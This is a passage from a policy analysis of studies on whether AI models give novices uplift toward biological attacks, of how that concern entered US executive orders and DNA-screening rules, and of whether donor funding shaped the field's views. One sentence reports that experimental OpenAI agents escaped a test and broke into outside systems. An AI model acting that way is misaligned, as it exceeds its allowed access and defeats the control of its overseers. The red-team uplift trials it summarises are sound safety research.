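In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more alarming headline finding, that AI made beginners 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems they could work on at a computer. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and named no funder in its acknowledgements.

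The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. That is still a large effect, and the uncertainty range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would indicate no effect.

Beginners with AI scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions that SecureBio scientists helped develop. Beginners without AI scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. A leading model working alone had earlier outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts scored higher on the fourth, about molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

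The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks because the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The trial was also small. Ten people without a science background answered most of the question sets, each alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with science or engineering training worked on the coding problems.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight task sets, where participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper and suspected that this had removed most of AI's advantage. The result gives a little support to the critic's question about substitutes, since AI may help a lot with finding the right source but much less once a person has it. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result needs repeating.

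Both trials used models from about the same period, including several of the same ones, so the models' age cannot explain why the results differ so much. The results probably differ because answering a hard question about an experiment is different from carrying one out. Hong and colleagues suggested that beginners often cannot tell when a model is wrong or what to ask next. An expert-level test score is good evidence of what a model knows, but much weaker evidence of what a beginner can do with the model's help.

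### Trials by AI companies

AI developers have also run their own trials. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic tests in which the company's models noticeably helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The results contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, within the two to three years that Anthropic had predicted in 2023. Such company trials have typically had only eight to ten participants.

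Amazon researchers and the firm Nemesys Insights ran a larger study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. One group planned with a model from the start, a second planned without one, and a third planned without one and then used the model to revise its plans. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

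The experts sometimes rated the instructions in the AI-assisted plans as highly as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. But the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. As in the laboratory trial, good advice did not reliably make people more capable. The participants only wrote plans. Amazon was also assessing its own model before release, so it had a commercial interest in a reassuring result.

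The developer of a model called Beam used a November 2026 trial to test whether releasing it would add to the danger from models that people could already use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten beginners planned with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but the median was zero in both groups. Two people earned all of Kimi's points and one person earned all of Beam's, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial had no internet-only group, so it also can't show whether either model is more useful than a search engine.

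### What a given amount of uplift would mean

A government could not judge how worried to be from an estimate of uplift alone, even a precise one. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to work out how much concern a given uplift warrants for attacks by individuals or very small groups. GovAI published the report, and had also published the policy paper that the critic attacked.

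Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a virus, how many would try it and escape detection, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many would die. If AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

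These figures are extremely uncertain. The 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%, so its low end is no greater than the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters gave a somewhat lower central estimate of 0.6%. The calculation is most useful for showing what size of effect a trial should be designed to detect.

In the laboratory trial, the completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and by a standard calculation the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points lower to about 7 points higher. This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of the ten-point threshold, even though the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Righetti was also one of the trial's senior authors. The comparison is imperfect because most participants were still undergraduates and the work was easier than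 making a real virus. The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which give more accurate advice.

### Do the results follow the money?

| Study | Money or employer | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | No funder named; two authors at SecureBio | None | Groups reported extensive help from chatbots |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Model with and without safeguards, 17 people | Nobody obtained everything on the checklist |
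| RAND, 2024 | RAND, whose donors include Open Philanthropy | AI or internet only, 15 teams | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Sentinel Bio, Frontier Model Forum, Packard Foundation | AI or internet only, 153 people | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | No funder named; staff of Scale AI and SecureBio | AI or internet only, 57 people | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without |
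| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Amazon | AI or internet only | No confirmed uplift in biology |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | Beam's developer | Beam or Kimi K3, 20 people | Median of zero for both |

Only four of these trials compared AI with the internet alone. Of the two with some connection to Open Philanthropy, RAND's found no significant difference, while the trial by SecureBio and Scale AI found a large one. An allied donor and the AI industry helped pay for the laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit in its main outcome. Amazon's study could not confirm any benefit in biology.

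Four trials are too few to detect an effect of funding. Even if both trials connected to Open Philanthropy had found uplift and the other two had not, chance alone would produce that split one time in six, given two positive results among four trials. The actual results do not split that way.

The task participants were given predicts the results better than who funded the study. AI helped a great deal with questions answered on a computer. It made no confirmed difference to written biological attack plans in the two studies that included an internet-only group, or to the completion of laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different designs and recommends separately measuring how people find information, plan, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure.

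The charge that Open Philanthropy bought a result therefore has little support, if it means that the funder dictated findings. The 2023 critic's objection to the design was stronger. Neither the class nor the open-weights study had a search-engine group, so neither could have found that chatbots were no more useful than a search engine, even if that were true. Open Philanthropy funded the open-weights study without insisting on such a group, and both papers recommended new safeguards or laws without that comparison. This looks more like weak quality control among people who already expected the danger than like a purchased result, but a legislator relying on the footnotes would have been misled either way.

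The laboratory trial and RAND's trial could both have contradicted people who believed in the danger, and to some extent they did. However, the laboratory trial's funders had different interests. Biosecurity donors might welcome evidence of danger, while AI companies might prefer evidence that their products are harmless. A null result that companies helped pay for is good evidence that biosecurity donors don't control the findings, but weaker evidence that the companies don't.

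The published record also omits trials that researchers abandoned or kept private. Funders could make these gaps easier to check by requiring researchers to register the design of every funded trial in advance, as Active Site did, and by listing the trials that never produced a paper. They could also pay for the joint work with sceptics that the critic proposed in 2023.

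## How the shared view entered government policy

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI and included several measures against biological weapons. RAND staff had contributed to the order. Six weeks before it was signed, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, gave senators recommendations that resembled parts of it. RAND's involvement is the best-documented case of an organization funded by Open Philanthropy helping to bring the AI-bio threat narrative into policy. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which makes it possible to see whether the idea can continue to influence policy without sympathetic officials.

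### What the order required

In an executive order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to demand information from companies training powerful models. They had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether a model was "lowering the barrier to entry" for biological weapons, according to the order's text on the US government's govinfo site.

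The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to reach the general threshold and less than 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

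The lower threshold was a sensible way to cover the biological design tools that Sandbrink had distinguished from chatbots, because those tools need much less computing power. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. The threshold could cover a large model for designing harmless enzymes and miss a small one trained on dangerous viruses. A company whose model exceeded the threshold only had to report it, and could still train and publish it.

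The executive order's other main biological measure was to screen purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, on the grounds that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse. Biden gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework for checking both the sequences and the customers. The framework was only meant to "encourage" suppliers to screen, and those with no federally funded customers could ignore it. But agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed it.

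Biden also asked for more evidence. The Department of Homeland Security had to study how AI might help people make biological and other weapons and recommend any rules on training or publishing models. The Pentagon had to pay the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity, including whether the government's data on pathogens was safe to use for training. The government was acting against a danger while still studying how large it was, but most of the early measures were inexpensive and easy to reverse.

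### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a Senate subcommittee that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He cited no study for this, and the only other work in his footnotes is earlier testimony by Jason Matheny, RAND's president. Four months later, RAND published its comparison of 15 teams, in which chatbots made no significant difference to attack plans. A model can "assist" someone without making much difference, but senators could easily have taken the statement to mean more.

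RAND noted that the testimony gave Alstott's own opinions and was not a research publication, so its usual research review probably did not apply. The testimony did not mention Open Philanthropy. The other two witnesses were Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen, who ran an AI centre at another Washington think tank (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023).

Senator Ted Cruz later wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with Section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security.

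| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters; Commerce drafts identity checks for foreign customers only | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations keep them secure | Developers above the same threshold report what security they have | Partial |
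| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Weak |
| Companies and government share safety problems under a legal safe harbour | No equivalent | None |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines verify their customers | Framework covers customer checks; compulsory only for federally funded purchases | Partial |
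| Suppliers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Framework covers sequence screening, with no length set; compulsory only for federally funded purchases | Partial |

On this reading, the order adopted four of Alstott's six recommendations in part, one weakly, one not at all, and none in full. Cruz was right that the two documents have a lot in common, since five of the six subjects come up in the order, but he was wrong if he meant that Biden had adopted the recommendations. He supported the claim by telling readers, in a footnote, to compare the documents.

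The independent assessments Alstott recommended would have let the government delay a model's release, but Biden's order included no such power. Alstott compared the assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. Of his recommendations, this one was closest to the licensing plan he had sent to congressional staff in April.

Even the parts that match differ in scope. Alstott suggested that the cluster rules might apply above 10,000 advanced chips. A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold. (The number is lower for less precise arithmetic, which the same chips do faster.) The order would have covered fewer clusters than Alstott suggested.

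The strongest sign of a common source is the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which two groups are unlikely to have picked by chance within six weeks of each other. But Alstott could have given it to the White House, or heard it from former colleagues who were already working on the order. His testimony did not include the lower threshold for biological models, the provision that most clearly joined the two fields. RAND may have proposed that threshold privately, or someone else may have.

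### What Politico found

In December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. Schreckinger (2023) interviewed him about the story a few days later in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. Bordelon had obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about the organization's AI work. Some worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy since taking Open Philanthropy's money.

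Bordelon did not think it was unusual for former White House officials at a think tank to keep advising the White House. Bordelon thought the bigger problem was their link to an ideological movement that was also closely associated with the leading AI companies. Even critics, Bordelon wrote, thought most of these people sincerely believed in the danger.

Accounts differ on how much of the executive order RAND wrote. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz summarized Politico as reporting that Alstott and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) included "drafting the final documents" in RAND's work. Politico's and the spokesperson's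 accounts are compatible, since an initial recommendation can take the form of a long draft. DailyAI's account probably overstates what Politico found.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, defended its role as normal, saying that RAND does research and then shares it with policymakers. He had told Politico in October that the year's gifts from Open Philanthropy had not affected RAND's recommendations about long-term dangers from AI.

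Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center, gave VentureBeat a more specific defence. The center worked on biological threats and emerging technologies, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Nevo said that neither he nor the center had been directly involved in the order or known about it. He pointed out that the order's provisions on protecting model weights were already among the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House, months before his own report on the subject. So the White House had at least one other source for the idea behind Alstott's second recommendation. Nevo allowed that the center's work may have indirectly influenced other parts of the order. He did not name them, but the center also studied DNA screening.

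### Who asked, who wrote and who decided

A think tank that helps with an executive order may be providing a technical service or trying to change policy. RAND is providing a service if the White House has already decided to regulate DNA orders and asks it for suitable wording. If RAND suggests the regulation and supplies the wording unasked, it is trying to change policy. Officials decide whether to use the text either way, but in the second case they may never have considered the subject without RAND.

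An AI researcher quoted by Politico drew a similar distinction, according to Liberty Nation, an opinion site. The researcher argued that RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" because it initially recommended key provisions instead of just helping the administration carry out its own priorities. RAND's spokesperson had similarly described its work as initial recommendations. The two sides therefore seem to agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether it was proper.

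It is unclear whether the White House asked for the recommendations. Emails and dated drafts would settle this, and would also be a better basis for comparison than Alstott's testimony, because RAND may have proposed something milder in private than he did in public.

The differences between the testimony and the order suggest that officials made their own decisions, but some of those officials came from the same circle. While Matheny was at the White House, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". That answers the charge that donors gave him orders, but RAND's proposals probably still found a more receptive audience in a White House that had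 recruited from CSET.

### Senator Cruz's letter

Cruz wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. He complained mainly about free speech, describing Section 4 as a plan "to control speech" and connecting it with misinformation research that RAND had done for the Department of Homeland Security. Section 4 asks officials to study ways of labelling AI-generated content and preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, but it does not regulate which opinions a model may express. Cruz's description left out biological weapons, the subject of some of the section's most detailed provisions.

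Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This is wrong, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and neither company controlled it. Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and the OpenAI grant gave Cruz grounds to ask about conflicts of interest. But his description implied that Open Philanthropy was part of the industry, which would make profit the obvious motive for everything it funded.

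The letter also wrongly described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he had left the previous December. Cruz correctly pointed out that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

Senator Cruz's questions to RAND were better than his account of the order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists five, beginning with a request that RAND explain its part in the drafting in detail. Cruz also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order and of anyone there paid by another organization, which would have included Horizon fellows. He gave RAND two weeks to answer, but it does not appear to have published a reply.

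### What survived under Trump

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the requirement to report large models. The DNA screening framework initially survived because OSTP had issued it as a separate document in April 2024. In May 2025, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

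The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It called for federally funded institutions to buy from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and for the government to enforce these requirements rather than trust suppliers' assurances. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers and for the government to test advanced models for security risks. The administration had rejected Biden's approach to AI, but it kept one of that approach's main biological measures and asked for a stricter version.

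It is unclear who put the measure there. OSTP led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Other officials, especially David Sacks, were openly hostile to the funder's network, but OSTP's director was Michael Kratsios, the listed Horizon board member, so the idea probably had some support in government.

On November 5, 2026, the White House finally replaced Biden's framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that, under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of a DNA strand. They must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has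 verified, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The Trump administration's policy is closer to Alstott's fifth and sixth recommendations than Biden's order was, and it uses the length of 50 that he proposed. Many specialists could have suggested the same number, so the match doesn't show that Trump's officials took it from him. Like Biden's rule, the policy depends on federal research money, whereas Alstott had asked for rules without that limit.

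*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science, describes gaps that three scientists saw in the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the job. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought an attacker might get around the policy by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for machines cover only new ones, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Gronvall would put more resources into vaccines and hospitals, which also help in a natural pandemic.

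The Trump administration also had its own reasons for concern about biology. Its July 2026 policy on high-risk research called for monitoring dangers from AI, but Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, explained it mainly in terms of research too risky to pursue. His example was dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). An official can support DNA screening because scientists seem to need closer supervision, without accepting anything that Open Philanthropy's grantees have written about chatbots.

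Oversight of AI models took longer to return. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reported in May that national security concerns were pushing the administration towards policies it had criticized. By then the models were much more capable than in 2023, which is a simpler explanation for the shift than a change in White House advisers.

### Who wrote the proposals in 2026

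Because the new policy covers only buyers with federal funding, the debate has moved to Congress. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require every supplier that sells to American customers to carry out screening and undergo audits and mock attacks. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, supports universal screening and describes another bipartisan bill that would have NIST write technical standards.

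Organizations with money from Open Philanthropy or its allied donors still supply much of the policy detail. NTI wants Congress to merge two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and wants the result to include binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year and tests of whether screening software can recognize AI-designed sequences. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to NTI was partly for this kind of work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* offers compliance checklists and a sample form that suppliers could use under the 2024 framework.

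Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that Eric Gastfriend initially funded, sent OSTP its own *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* in 2025. In it, ARI urged Congress to put screening into law so that suppliers would not face "policy whiplash between administrations".

In June 2026 staff at Sentinel Bio, an allied donor that had also paid for proposals, published a strategy for the whole field. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) summarized it that November. By 2030 Sentinel's staff want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They want legitimate customers to still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers to struggle to tell which suppliers might let an order through. That last aim may conflict with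 the new federal policy, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and a list of those would help an attacker identify the rest.

A donor that publishes numerical policy targets is more directive than one that gives general support and lets the grantee choose the subject. But outsiders can compare Sentinel's published targets with its grantees' proposals, which they could not do with RAND's unpublished drafts.

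The coalition is now much wider than the funder's grantees. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, helped organize an open letter for compulsory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies. Some of them have commercial reasons to support the requirement. It would stop competitors that don't screen from undercutting the DNA companies that already pay to do so, and it would put the burden of preventing misuse on someone other than the AI companies. We would also need to know who funds the conservative think tanks before counting them as independent support.

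The nucleic acid screening policy is older than any of these campaigns. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that companies could choose to use. AI gave officials a new reason to adopt a measure that specialists had spent two decades developing. This history probably helps explain why screening outlasted the computing thresholds, which had no similar history and few supporters outside AI policy.

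Britain has moved in the same direction. In October 2024, the Labour government, which had taken office that July, published voluntary guidance for suppliers on DNA screening. A year earlier, Politico had reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The article named none of these researchers, and its claim, even if accurate, concerned AI rules rather than DNA screening.

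American rules may eventually influence foreign suppliers more than their own governments' advice does. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins centre, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that suppliers abroad may adopt screening just to keep selling to Americans. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Hopkins still recommends expanding the American companies that sell screening services, which would give those companies an interest in keeping the requirement.

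## Did shared funding produce the shared view?

Many of the organizations behind the screening proposals share a donor and describe the danger in similar terms. They may agree because donors changed their grantees' views, chose people who already agreed, or reacted to the same developments as their grantees did. These explanations can also combine. For example, a donor might choose an expert who is already worried, a new AI model might worry that expert more, and the grant might then pay for the expert to write about it.

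### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a field has 100 experts and donors fund 30 of them. Some years later, 27 of the 30 believe that AI makes biological attacks much more likely. Each row of the table shows a different history that leads to this result.

| Explanation | Worried among the 30 funded, before grants | Afterwards | Worried among the 70 unfunded, before | Afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
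| Influence | 12 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Selection | 27 | 27 | 13 | 13 |
| Common cause | 12 | 27 | 28 | 63 |

All three histories end with 27 worried grantees, so we can't tell them apart by surveying grantees or mapping grants. We also need to know what the grantees thought before their first grant, and what similar people without grants came to think.

If funding changed grantees' views, they should have moved towards the donors' view after their grants began, and some should have moved back after the grants ended. If donors selected people who already agreed with them, grantees should have held the view before they were funded. If events changed experts' views, funded and unfunded experts should have moved together, soon after those events.

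Influence and selection would both make dissent rare among grantees. If a common cause explains the shared view, grantees should disagree with one another about as much as everyone else does. Dissent voiced only in private is a more specific sign of influence, because it suggests that people who doubt the donors' view expect saying so publicly to hurt them. Selection can create that expectation, because once people know that donors prefer grantees who share their views, anyone who wants another grant has a reason to appear to agree.

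Selection can also distort a debate without changing anyone's mind. In the second row, 40 of the 100 experts are worried. Suppose each funded expert has the time and staff to brief officials three times a year, while each unfunded expert can do so only once. Officials then hear 160 briefings, of which 94, or 59%, come from worried experts, even though only 40% of the field is worried. Much of the criticism of Open Philanthropy is really about this effect.

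### Before and after the grants

The clearest change after a grant was at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose staff turned to global catastrophic biological risks within months of the 2017 award. The change was in the scale of the disasters they focused on and did not involve AI.

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, had recently worked at the centre. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from late 2023, she claimed that superiors there repeatedly pushed researchers to focus on catastrophic biological risks, even if that meant ignoring other topics. She said they did so explicitly to secure more grants from Open Philanthropy.

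A spokesperson for the centre replied that its work on large-scale threats "long predated" the first grant, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. Neither reply fully answers Connell's claim. An organization can study a subject for years and still give it more weight to please a donor, and Connell had talked about catastrophic risks, a much wider category than existential ones. But the spokesperson also said that the centre had held only one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology, which Open Philanthropy did not fund. If that is right, Connell's account is evidence that the funding influenced how much attention the centre gave to catastrophic risks in general, but only weak evidence that it influenced the centre's work on AI.

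The timing of the AI warnings fits the common-cause explanation better. Holden Karnofsky had described the general danger of AI misuse in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave Johns Hopkins and NTI tens of millions of dollars over the next six years. Yet the main reports on AI and biology came only in 2023, after ChatGPT. Donors could not have selected the two organizations in 2016 and 2017 for a view about chatbots that nobody yet held. They may have selected them for the older view that technology was making pathogens easier to produce, to which AI only added a new example. Influence also remains possible, because the funder's own biosecurity staff seem to have taken up AI at about the same time.

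In AI safety as a whole, money has sometimes come before research and sometimes after it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a July 2026 analysis of 323 events in the field's history, reports that itemized governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of the publications. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) attracted about 37 times as much research attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. So donors may have helped create AI governance as a research subject, while interpretability grew largely without them. The governance figures are weak evidence, though, because those quoted skip 2019, when CSET alone received $55 million, three times the 2023 total. The analysis also has no separate category for biology.

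### Doubters on the payroll

Some people at funded organizations did not share the donors' view. Two biosecurity researchers told Politico that they had seen little or no evidence that current or future AI models would significantly raise biological risks. They asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from the groups linked to effective altruism that funded their organizations.

Donors were funding at least two people who disagreed with them, which is evidence against the idea that they funded only people who already shared their views. But these people asked for anonymity, as we would expect if funding discouraged open dissent. A search of published papers will therefore underestimate dissent.

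RAND's null result on chatbots, by contrast, was public dissent. Such a finding is easier to publish than an attack on the donors' priorities because it comes from an experiment on a question that interests the donors.

### People the donors never paid

Officials in the second Trump administration are a useful test because several of them were openly hostile to the funder's movement, effective altruism. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A month later, the president's new task force on superintelligence commissioned a report on AI risks, including biosecurity, and asked Michael to set up a way to report AI incidents (Hashim and Irwin). The administration had already kept DNA screening and made it stricter. Officials who wanted to defeat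 the movement therefore had independent reasons to take some of its argument seriously.

One reason was probably the AI models themselves. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described how, by May 2026, officials who had sneered at safety concerns were close to panic over what a new model could do. But the worry was about its ability to find weaknesses in software, and someone can think AI is dangerous in cybersecurity without believing it helps terrorists with biological viruses.

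Representative Ted Lieu changed position in a similar way. In late 2023, an advocate from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged him to restrict openly released models. Lieu was noncommittal and said he wasn't sure that AI posed the earth-shaking threats the group described. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test and broken into outside systems. Two days later, Lieu introduced a bill to require an off switch and wrote that the danger was "no longer theoretical". The incident apparently persuaded him after lobbying had failed. But Wang (2026) points out in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that Anthropic ranked second among Lieu's campaign contributors for 2025 and 2026, so his change of position is also consistent with influence by a different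 donor.

Agreement among scientists is harder to interpret. The appeals signed by Frances Arnold, George Church and others show that people with established careers outside the donors' network are also concerned. However, NTI, a grantee, organized the appeal that Church signed, and the scientists' employers may have received grants that didn't involve them. Several AI companies also concluded that, without safeguards, their models might help novices make biological weapons. These findings are more credible because they cost the companies money, though Anthropic's links to the donors make it a poor example of an independent company.

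The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, helped organize the 2026 letter for compulsory screening. Its support is more surprising because in 2023 its executive director, Zach Graves, mocked parts of effective altruism and said that it could lead people to put "a lot of weight on very unlikely existential risks". Evidently, people can reject the movement's philosophy and still support requiring DNA companies to check their customers.

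Others without an obvious link to the donors were not convinced. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated, but it would not rule out catastrophe and worried about dangerous capabilities spreading quickly with little warning. In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* responds to that demand. Both the committee and the editors were discussing AI's threat to humanity in general, not uplift in biology, so they rejected only part of the donors' view.

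| Observation | Influence | Selection | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins studied engineered viruses before its first grant | Against | For | For |
| Its staff took up catastrophic risks soon after the 2017 grant | For | Unclear | Unclear |
| Long-standing grantees' main AI reports followed ChatGPT | Unclear | Against | For |
| RAND published a null result | Against | Against | For |
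| Researchers at grantees doubted the threat, but only anonymously | For | Against | Unclear |
| Trump officials hostile to the movement kept DNA screening | Against | Unclear | For |
| AI companies reported possible help to novices | Against | Unclear | For |
| Prominent scientists joined the warnings | Against | Unclear | For |
| Raji, Venkatasubramanian and a Lords committee were not persuaded | For | For | Against |

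Some rows are stronger evidence than others, so adding them up would be misleading. "Against" is also a matter of degree, since a donor could influence some grantees strongly and RAND hardly at all.

The last row fits influence and selection, but it also fits everyone having seen the same evidence and judged it by different standards. The first row fits both selection and common cause, because Johns Hopkins may have impressed the donors by noticing the danger early. The timing of the 2023 reports could mean that grantees were responding to ChatGPT itself or to donors who had responded to it. The evidence for influence is strongest on how much attention grantees gave to catastrophe and what their staff felt able to say, and much weaker on whether they thought AI was a biological threat.

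### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientists who criticized Open Philanthropy in 2023, care at least as much about the work its grantees displace as about the grantees' conclusions. Venkatasubramanian thinks lawmakers have little time for technology. If he is right, well-funded warnings about pandemics could leave them hardly any time for biased facial recognition. Lieu said that very few of the people lobbying him asked him to regulate facial recognition because of bias.

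Both critics also thought the funded evidence was poor. Raji said that the information in one funded study of chatbots was all available through Google, and Venkatasubramanian asked how likely the predicted catastrophes were and what the claims were based on. He had a reasonable case that lawmakers should address a harm with thousands of documented victims before a danger with none.

The criticism has also spread through academic work. *Whose Safety?* (2026), on AI and racism against Black people, argues that the AI safety movement's concern with catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Companies write these frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that AI already affects.

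Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the crowding-out claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

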